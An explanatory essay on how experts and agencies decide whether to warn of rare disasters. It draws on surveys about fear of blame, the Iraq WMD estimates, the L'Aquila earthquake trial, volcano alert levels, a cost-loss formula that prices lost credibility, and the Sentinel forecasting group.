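In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. They could recommend spending USD 10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without it, the virus would kill millions. If the toll were two million, the vaccine would save 100,000 lives on average, at USD 100,000 each. That is far less than the US government is usually willing to spend to save a life.

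Half the participants would have to warn under their own names, and half could warn anonymously. The researchers assured both groups that decision-makers would take them seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group, while worry about blame averaged 4.12 and 2.90 respectively. Fear of blame therefore made people less willing to warn, but even those who had to give their names leaned slightly towards warning.

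Another study compared a storm that had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people with one that had a 99% chance of killing one million. Expected deaths were almost the same. The 539 American participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously when the storm was unlikely. Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity in both cases. But the unlikely storm was also 100 times as deadly, so some people may have feared being linked to such an extreme claim rather than being wrong.

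The researchers found the same pattern among people who might have to give warnings. They asked 498 elected local policymakers in the US to imagine warning, in a newspaper article, that their municipality could lose revenue. The policymakers preferred anonymity more strongly when warning of a 1% chance of losing USD 100 million than of a 99% chance of losing USD 1 million, but the difference was only 0.27 points on a five-point scale. Another 500 participants, who had published at leading AI conferences, worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe risk from AI than for warning of a likely, moderate one.

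Participants were more reluctant to warn when they would be the only warner, or when the risk was speculative and lacked objective evidence. They were much more willing to warn if others already had. A few people who think the danger is very likely, or who care little about their reputation, could therefore start a cascade of warnings by making it safer for others to speak. This could also spread a false alarm, so a long list of signatures on a warning may partly reflect how safe it has become to sign.

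People are right to expect some blame. Judges and lawyers surveyed by Caviola and colleagues considered a decision to warn less justified if the disaster had not occurred. But all these studies involved imagined situations, and the anonymous warners were promised that officials would listen. In practice an anonymous warning is easier to ignore, because nobody can check the warner's record or motives. The studies show that anonymity makes people more willing to speak, but they don't show that it leads to better decisions.

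Scientists show signs of the same fear. The physicist Francesco Calogero wrote an article criticising the official assessment of whether RHIC, an American particle collider, could create a dangerous form of matter. He thanked several colleagues without naming them, which *The Black Hole Case* (2009) takes as a sign that being linked to such a worry could damage a physicist's standing. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, argues that scientists who warn of new technological dangers may face disapproval both for being doomsayers and for holding unconventional views. There is little data on new dangers, so anyone who warns early has to speculate.

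Experts with the best reputations may be the most cautious. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which advisers avoid recommending risky actions because visible failures make them look less able. In the model, a failure does more harm to a highly rated adviser, so advisers demand stronger evidence as their reputations grow. This would make eminent scientists slow to warn if false alarms are the more visible failures, but quick to warn if misses are more visible.

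### Why people exaggerate

An alarm can bring attention and money, and the forecaster's dilemma favours people who always predict disaster. According to Tetlock and Mellers, officials want intelligence analysts to tell them something new, although the best forecast is often that things will stay as they are. An analyst who keeps predicting no change may be accurate and still seem useless.

Some warners also sell the remedy, as Y2K consultants did, and critics accuse AI companies of using alarm to advertise their products. Specialists in nuclear proliferation also had a motive to exaggerate, but in the long-range forecasting study they overestimated the danger less than other forecasters did.

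Warning can also protect people from blame after a disaster. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) list the "right mistake" defence among the common objections to judging analysts by their accuracy. Politicians encourage exaggeration when they refuse to accept any risk of a miss. Few politicians would admit tolerating even a small chance that analysts will overlook a plot to set off a radioactive bomb in an American city. Taken literally, that refusal requires analysts to accept any number of false alarms.

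People can face social punishment for doubting an alarm as well as for raising one, depending on what their colleagues and the public already believe. *The Black Hole Case* cites a medical researcher who thought doctors were diagnosing Lyme disease too often and said that if a newspaper quoted him, "I'm as good as dead".

An expert who fears blame for both false alarms and misses may be safest saying something too vague to be wrong. Tetlock and Mellers invent a typical forecast in which North Korea will "quite likely" continue its threats, although a change of leader raises "the possibility of sharp policy shifts". Its author could claim success whether North Korea did nothing new, attacked Seoul or opened up its economy.

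### Accountability ping-pong

Tetlock and Mellers call it "accountability ping-pong" when critics attack an agency first for one kind of error and then for the other. After a miss, the agency lowers its threshold and gives more warnings. Some turn out to be false alarms, people accuse it of crying wolf, and it raises the threshold again until the next miss. Throughout, it gets no better at telling dangerous cases from safe ones.

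Such swings can be worse than leaving the threshold unchanged. For example, an agency's evidence for dangerous and safe cases might follow two bell curves centered two standard deviations apart, as in the example of the two people with equally good memories for faces. The table shows the errors this agency would make among 100 dangerous and 100 safe cases.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
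| High, after criticism for a false alarm | 50 | 2 |
| Middle | 16 | 16 |
| Low, after criticism for a miss | 2 | 50 |

An agency that spends half its time at each extreme averages 26 misses and 26 false alarms, compared with 16 of each if it stays in the middle. So even critics who disagree about which error is worse should prefer a steady threshold to one that swings this far.

Tetlock and Mellers admit that nobody knows how well intelligence agencies tell real threats from false ones, or how much they could improve. Criticism doesn't always make agencies swing between warning too much and warning too little. In Miller's record of proliferation estimates, false alarms fell sharply while the hit rate stayed about the same.

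### From one mistake about Iraq to another

By November 1990, shortly before the first Gulf War, US analysts had found no coordinated nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. They judged that Iraq would probably not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the war they learned that its programme was much broader and much closer to success than almost anyone had expected. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a US presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, concludes that this discovery strongly influenced later assessments.

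A second failure came with the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which critics accused the agencies of failing to "connect the dots". In October 2002 the agencies reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a weapon by the end of the decade. They also reported that Iraq had biological weapons and probably up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991 and no significant weapons stockpiles. Critics then accused the agencies of connecting too many dots. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) notes that a later dispute over Iran led some observers to suspect the agencies of trying to restrain policy.

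The sequence fits accountability ping-pong, but the timing fits less well. If embarrassment over 1990 had simply lowered the analysts' threshold, the false alarm should have come sooner, but as late as 1997 they reported no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear work. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that the sudden change in 2002 suggested undue influence from policymakers, though it did not prove this. The 2001 attacks or new evidence could also explain the change.

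The most important new evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They were actually for rockets, and they matched the dimensions and material of rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Without the tubes, the CIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which had more expertise in nuclear technology, thought the tubes were not for centrifuges but reached the same conclusion from Iraq's other activities. The estimate reported that most agencies agreed on the conclusion, which hid the disagreement between these two about the evidence.

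The WMD Commission said analysts had also shifted the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Some treated contrary evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story". Someone who counts both suspicious and innocent facts as signs of a weapons programme will warn whether or not there is one. This is worse than setting the threshold too low, because it destroys the ability to tell a real programme from a false alarm.

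Almost all the information about mobile biological weapons plants came from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Defence officials failed to withdraw reports from another source after discovering that he was a fabricator. Western intelligence services also shared reports without identifying their sources, so several services could repeat one person's claim and seem to confirm it. These failures would have misled an agency with any reasonable threshold for warning.

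By the time the findings reached the president, they looked more certain than they were. His daily intelligence briefings sometimes had headlines more alarming than the articles below them, and repeated reports from one source could look like new confirmation. When officials edited the 2002 estimate to match a public version, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from its summary. Leaders may welcome such certainty. In The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the political scientist Robert Jervis says that presidents want clear answers both to persuade the public and to sleep at night.

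The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, and every analyst denied it. This is only moderately reassuring, because people may not notice such pressure or want to admit it. One Energy Department analyst told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. Earlier misses probably made analysts quicker to suspect Iraq, but bad sources and untested assumptions explain more of the error.

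### Are officials too sure of themselves?

Iraq is a single case, and larger samples better show whether officials tend to be overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries. The officials were studying at four defence colleges, and each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. One statement was that NATO members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

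Statements that the officials thought were 90% likely to be true were true only about 58% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. Two minutes of reading about earlier officials' overconfidence improved the average from 0.291 to 0.274, still worse than 0.25.

The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they saw. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions, such pairs added up to 110% on average.

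Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives, but it is not necessarily a bias towards alarm. Officials with this habit would overestimate the chance that a country is building a bomb if asked whether it is, but underestimate that chance if asked whether it is not. In 2002 the question was whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons. Friedman suggests that analysts might have done better by comparing several explanations for the tubes, including that they were for rockets.

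Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, judged professional analysts much more favourably. They scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their main fault was underconfidence. When they said 75%, for instance, about 90% would have been more accurate. They did not generally overestimate the chance that events would happen, since their average forecast almost exactly matched the share that did.

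The two studies measured different things. Friedman's officials answered quickly and alone, often on subjects outside their own work. The Canadian analysts were specialists who wrote about their own regions and consulted colleagues, and their managers reviewed each forecast. Mandel and Barnes think having to defend a judgement to sceptical readers made the analysts cautious. The underconfidence was greater on questions that mattered more to policymakers, which supports this explanation.

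Question difficulty may also explain part of the difference. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Mandel and Barnes reply that their analysts were more underconfident on the harder forecasts. But the analysts chose what to forecast, and 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Even their harder questions may therefore have been easier than Friedman's. Mandel and Barnes also left out forecasts that were too vague to score. When they counted the vaguest as 50%, the Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.097, which is still very good.

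Underconfidence can lead to too many warnings when the threshold for acting is low. The correction that best fitted the Canadian forecasts lowers a 10% forecast to less than 1%. A policymaker who acts on any risk above 5% would respond to the original forecast but not to the corrected one. The officials in Friedman's survey made the opposite error. Statements they thought only 10% likely to be true were true 32% of the time. If they misjudged dangers in the same way, they would ignore some that they should act on. But catastrophes are far rarer than true statements in the survey, so an official who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance may well be overestimating it.

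### Prosecuted for a reassurance

By early 2009, months of small tremors had frightened people around the Italian city of L'Aquila. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, believed he could predict earthquakes from radon gas. In late March he warned of an earthquake in the nearby town of Sulmona. None came, and the authorities reported him to the police for causing panic.

On 31 March six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, met in L'Aquila to assess the risk. De Bernardinis told a television interviewer there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, an idea seismologists reject. The deadly earthquake struck six days later. Some families who would normally have slept outside after a tremor had stayed indoors.

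In 2012 a court sentenced all seven men to six years in prison. The prosecution argued that they had assessed the risk carelessly and given residents false reassurance. Many reports misdescribed the charge as failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do reliably. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

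The threat of prison after a miss gives experts a strong reason to warn about almost any tremor, though Giuliani's treatment gave them a reason not to. An expert who wanted to avoid both dangers would do best to give no public advice. Luciano Maiani, the physicist who led Italy's national commission on major risks, resigned after the convictions because he thought the commission could no longer work calmly.

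The case may also have made officials quicker to raise the alarm. In January 2013, authorities in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany advised people to spend the night outside, and no major earthquake followed. Officials might have given the same advice without the prosecution, so this one alert doesn't prove that it lowered their threshold for warning. The later acquittals reduced the legal threat, but only after the scientists had spent two years facing prison sentences.

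## How should warners manage false alarms?

Warners should seldom hold back a serious warning to protect their credibility. One false alarm usually damages trust less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests, and silence before a disaster can do far more harm. Warners can do more good by changing how they word warnings, what they check first and what they ask people to do. However, there is little evidence for some of these practices, and each can fail.

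### Putting a price on credibility

The cost-loss rule leaves out the trust that a warner loses after a false alarm. Let K be the harm a false alarm does by making people less likely to heed later warnings. A warning then costs C if the disaster is coming and C + K if it isn't, while silence costs L with probability p. The warner should speak when

p > (C + K) / (L + K)

If the precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100, a warning is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. If a false alarm causes a further loss, K, of 2, that threshold rises to about 3%. At a probability of 10%, the expected loss would then be 2.8 with a warning and 10 without one.

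Suppose people will face one more disaster of the same size while they still remember the false alarm, and responding to it would save them 99. If the false alarm makes them two percentage points less likely to respond, it does about 2 worth of harm, which corresponds to a K of 2. For the threshold to reach 50%, K would have to be 98, so a single false alarm would have to make people almost certain to ignore the next real danger.

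K is smaller when disasters are rarer. If there is only a 10% chance of another such disaster while people still remember the false alarm, the same loss of trust makes K 0.2 and the threshold 1.2%. Someone who sees signs of a once-in-a-century catastrophe therefore has little reason to save their credibility for a later warning.

K matters more when one source warns often, or when many agencies share a channel. US authorities sent more than 84,000 emergency alerts to phones in the system's first ten years, according to the magazine Nautilus. Users can opt out, and someone who does so after too many missing-person alerts may miss a tornado warning. The agency that sent the less urgent alerts doesn't suffer the consequences, so it has too little reason to send fewer.

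New Zealand's emergency agency, NEMA, sends phone alerts only for serious dangers that it has observed or considers more than 50% likely. It set this high bar because of warning fatigue, according to its *Official Information Act request relating to impact analysis and fatigue* (2025). By the formula above, a 50% threshold is right only if K equals L − 2C. When the precaution is a small burden, a false alarm would have to be nearly as bad as the disaster, which is hard to believe. The rule is easier to defend as a limit on the loudest channel, because the agency can announce less likely dangers in other ways.

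Misses also reduce trust. Nautilus describes an online experiment in which people paid for protection against extreme seasons. Those who received many false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not there was a warning, apparently because they no longer believed forecasts of safety. If M is the loss of trust from a miss, the threshold becomes (C + K) / (L + K + M). With K at 98, an M of 98 would lower it from 50% to 33%.

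### When the threshold affects the response

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) makes a stronger case for holding back. In its model, the share of people who respond to a warning is p raised to the power λ, where p is the probability threshold for issuing a warning and λ is higher when people tolerate false alarms less. If λ is 0, everyone responds to every warning. If λ is 1, someone who warns at a 60% probability gets a 60% response, and someone who warns at 1% gets a 1% response.

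Suppose λ is 0.2, the precaution costs 1% of the loss, and forecasts are spread almost evenly between 0% and 100%. About 40% of people respond if the warning threshold is 1%, and 79% respond if it is 30%. Raising the threshold to 30% cuts the total expected cost by about half, because the benefit of more people responding to serious dangers outweighs the harm of not warning about lesser ones.

That large saving depends on confident forecasts being common. When they are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, Roulston and Smith find that the best threshold is still high but saves less than 5%. People then respond only to near-certain warnings, which the warner can rarely give. Warnings about new technologies mostly resemble this case.

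Roulston and Smith also assume a link between threshold and response, which they say researchers understand poorly. The largest tornado survey found no clear link of this kind. Roulston and Smith's model suits an agency that issues hundreds of similar warnings, whereas the simpler formula with K suits someone deciding whether to give one unusual warning.

### Why not shade the warning?

A warner who believes the risk is 10% might say nothing to protect future trust, or say 50% to overcome indifference. Either choice may work once. But silence will no longer reassure listeners once they learn that the warner stays silent about risks below 30%. And if they learn that the warner exaggerates fivefold, they will divide every figure by five, including the honest ones.

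Roulston and Smith therefore argue that forecasters should always report their best estimate, however badly people respond to it. Withholding alerts below a published threshold is different from misreporting an estimate, because people can learn the rule. New Zealanders can find out that their phones receive no alert when the probability is below 50%, so they need not assume that no alert means they are safe. Protecting credibility is a good reason to hesitate before sounding an alarm, but not to misstate the probability.

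### Graded alerts

A yes-or-no alarm forces the warner to treat a 5% risk as either nothing or an emergency. Graded alerts allow a separate threshold for each response. Suppose that putting buses on standby near a volcano costs 1 and would save an extra 50 in an eruption, while evacuating costs 20 and would save 100. The buses are worthwhile above 2% and the evacuation above 20%. If the risk rises only to 5% before the volcano goes quiet, the buses will have been on standby but residents will not have evacuated unnecessarily.

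Volcano observatories have used graded alerts for decades, often with four colours from green to red. According to WOVO's *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, there is no international standard for these alerts except for aviation. Observatories raised the alert appropriately before only 19% of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes between 1990 and 2013. They never raised it for 39% of the eruptions, and for another 39% they raised it only after the eruption had begun. About a third of the alerts they issued were not followed by an eruption, though the volcanoes had generally shown signs of unrest.

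Adding alert levels doesn't make up for a lack of evidence or overcome a reluctance to warn. Many of the volcanic eruptions studied were small and gave little sign beforehand. Observatories with only one or two seismometers near the volcano raised the alert appropriately in 14% of cases, compared with 43% for those with three or four seismometers and other instruments. Being better able to tell which volcanoes were about to erupt probably helped more than the choice of alert colours.

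In *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, Papale objects that observatories define alert levels in vague terms such as "slight" or "elevated", which gives scientists wide discretion over when to change them. He accepts that levels work well when speed matters, as in warning airlines about ash, or when the response is cheap. For costly responses, each level needs a stated probability range and action.

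### An end date and a sign to watch for

People may stop noticing an alert that never ends, as the weakening response to air-raid alerts in Ukraine suggests. A warner can reduce this problem by giving a probability for a fixed period and stating what would end the alert or make it more serious.

In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated that, because of the risk of nuclear war, its readers would lose between 2 and 300 hours by staying in London for the next one to three months. It recommended leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The estimate was too wide to be much help in deciding whether to leave immediately, but readers who stayed had a specific event to watch for.

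An agency that issues warnings needs to be able to cancel an alarm as fast as it can raise one. On 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a false phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile, and the authorities took 38 minutes to send a correction. Some residents learned sooner from a congresswoman's online posts that the alert was false. If an agency can't yet tell whether a danger is real, it can say when it expects to know more. CIRES (2026), an American environmental research institute, describes a weather forecasting experiment that takes this approach.

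The evidence that putting an end date on a warning preserves trust is indirect, and some people will mistake the date for a promise that the danger will be over by then. A warner can also keep renewing the warning, as some people did with predictions of climate catastrophe. In that case, each period that passes without the predicted harm should count as another unfulfilled warning.

### A second check

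A second check can remove most false alarms when the danger is rare. The warner who examined 100,000 cases gave 90 correct warnings and 4,995 false alarms. If an independent check confirms 90% of the correct warnings and 5% of the false alarms, 81 correct warnings and about 250 false alarms remain. The number of false alarms per correct warning falls from about 55 to about three.

The check also adds nine misses. It spares people about 4,750 needless or unconfirmed responses. If each response does one unit of harm, the check does more harm than good once a disaster does more than about 530 units, even if the check itself does none. For a catastrophe 1,000 times as harmful as the precaution, people should take the precaution at once and use the check to decide whether to continue or do something more drastic.

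A check on an alarm must not share the alarm's weakness. In Petrov's case, the ground radar was separate from the satellites that raised the alarm. Intelligence services that rely on the same source, as some may have done over Iraq, cannot confirm one another's reports.

People who get no official confirmation that an alarm is real tend to look for it themselves. In July 2020 a crew accidentally set off the sirens below the Tolt Dam in Washington State, and people in the town of Carnation heard over a loudspeaker that the dam had failed. Seven more false alarms followed over about four years. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, and the mayor said nobody joined him at the evacuation site. Waiting could be fatal, because residents would have an hour at most to escape if the dam failed.

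Giving people a quick way to check an alarm may be more useful than telling them not to hesitate. In laboratory experiments, volunteers ignored many alarms when half or fewer were correct, but they ignored far fewer when they could look at the information behind each one. Their workload affected the result, so a check that suits an engineer at a desk may not suit a family trying to leave home.

### Precautions that people can undo

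A cheap, temporary precaution can be worthwhile when a permanent one is not. Suppose a new technology has a 3% chance of causing a loss of 100, and a permanent ban would prevent the loss but cost 20. Doing nothing costs 3 on average, so the ban is not justified. But if a pause costing 1 would show whether the danger was real, a government could pause, then ban the technology only if it proved dangerous. That policy would cost 1.6 on average.

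A pause for research is worth less if the research may be inconclusive or if someone else builds the technology in the meantime. The second problem is also the main weakness of staged release. Officials may also let a temporary pause drag on because nobody wants to be blamed for ending it too soon. Setting the end date at the start makes it harder for them to do so.

Near a volcano, authorities can close tourist areas, shut down furnaces and reduce fuel stocks before they order anyone to leave. Papale recommends preparing in steps like these so that a city is ready when the order comes. But evacuation takes time, which is a reason to order it earlier. In a reconstruction he describes of the 1631 eruption of Vesuvius, taking timing into account lowered the probability that justified an evacuation by 13% and would have brought the order forward by six days.

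### Explaining why nothing happened

According to *False Alarms and Near Misses*, people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. New Zealand's emergency agency also recommends explaining false alarms. Both documents give advice without reporting a test. The briefing note distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones.

An explanation is unlikely to restore trust if the fault keeps coming back. Seattle, which owns the dam, admitted that it had failed Carnation, and in October 2023 it installed a new warning system. Residents complained that the new siren was too quiet, and the following March it gave another false alarm.

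How a warner should explain a false alarm depends on its cause. If equipment failed, the agency can say what it has repaired. If the forecaster gave the event a 10% chance, they can publish all their 10% forecasts and show how many came true. If the forecaster misread the evidence, they should say so. If people averted the disaster, the warner needs evidence of what the precaution prevented, and should decide what would count as evidence before the outcome is known.

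### Who should set the threshold?

Forecasters are experts on how likely a danger is, but not on how much disruption a community should accept to avoid it. Papale argues that a volcanologist who raises an alert level is in effect deciding how much disruption to accept, because the level matters only through the actions it triggers. He wants scientists to state probabilities and officials with a public mandate to set the thresholds. Roulston and Smith reach a similar conclusion, because a forecaster who gives a yes-or-no warning has to guess both how much the precaution will burden people and how many false alarms they will tolerate.

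Dividing the work also makes mistakes easier to trace. If a town evacuates too often even though events forecast at 10% happen 10% of the time, the evacuation threshold is too low, and the officials who set it should be held responsible. Forecasters then have less reason to distort their estimates.

Few countries fully separate assessing a hazard from deciding how to respond to it. Japan's weather agency sets volcano alert levels that specify what people should do. Italy's civil protection department sets the alert levels there, but usually on the advice of a commission of scientists, who may still feel obliged to weigh the social consequences.

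Officials may not want a bare number, because they often have little time and a figure such as 3% is easy to ignore. Indonesia increasingly asks its volcanologists to recommend evacuations. Papale also discusses a study by Fearnley, which found that American scientists already considered social risks when they changed an alert level. She concluded that deliberating more openly about those risks would help, which is the opposite of his view.

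Experiments suggest that forecasts work best when they give both a probability and a recommendation, as in the road-salting game. In another experiment, firm recommendations were better than probabilities at persuading people to carry on as normal, but worse at persuading them to take the precaution. Forecasts that gave both kept most of both advantages.

If officials publish their threshold in advance, a warning can include a recommendation without leaving the decision to the forecaster. It could then read, "The chance of an eruption this week is 12%, and the council evacuates at 10%." This also works when there is no time for a meeting. The main obstacle is political, because an official who publishes a threshold of 10% is admitting that the town will sometimes stay put at 9% and people may die as a result.

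### Sentinel

Sentinel, a small group of forecasters that watches for signs of global catastrophe, already follows some of these practices. Its weekly brief gives probabilities with dates. In April 2026, for example, its forecasters estimated a 14% chance of a cyberattack causing more than USD 15 billion of damage within a year (Sempere, 2026, *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*). Individual estimates ran from 5% to 25%, so an official who would act at 10% could see that the forecasters disagreed about whether the risk reached that level.

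The brief's colour code is less useful. It was yellow in March and April 2026, during the war between the US and Iran, and green again by about the start of June (Sentinel, 2026). When a reader asked what the colours meant, Sentinel replied that they were "currently a bit undefined", so nobody can say whether the yellow alert was a false alarm.

Sentinel has had some successes. A week before its brief of 2 March 2026, it gave a 66% chance that the US would strike Iran before April, when the prediction market Polymarket put it at 20.5%. In early February it gave a 31% chance that Ali Khamenei would stop being Iran's supreme leader before April, compared with 19.5% on Polymarket. The US and Israel attacked at the end of February and killed him. But Sempere mentioned these two forecasts after the events, so they may be more accurate than its others. Readers have asked for regular calibration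 figures, and the dated briefs would let outsiders calculate their own.

Sentinel also planned to respond to emergencies. In its 2024 plan, the forecasters would alert a response team "when they deem the risk high enough", and then the public. They would have set the threshold themselves, although a volunteer team could disrupt people's lives far less than a government ordering an evacuation. Sur (2025) was still seeking money for an emergency alert system and a head of emergency response. By July 2026, Sentinel described the response team as "somewhat inactive". For now, Sentinel mainly supplies forecasts, and its readers have to choose their own thresholds.
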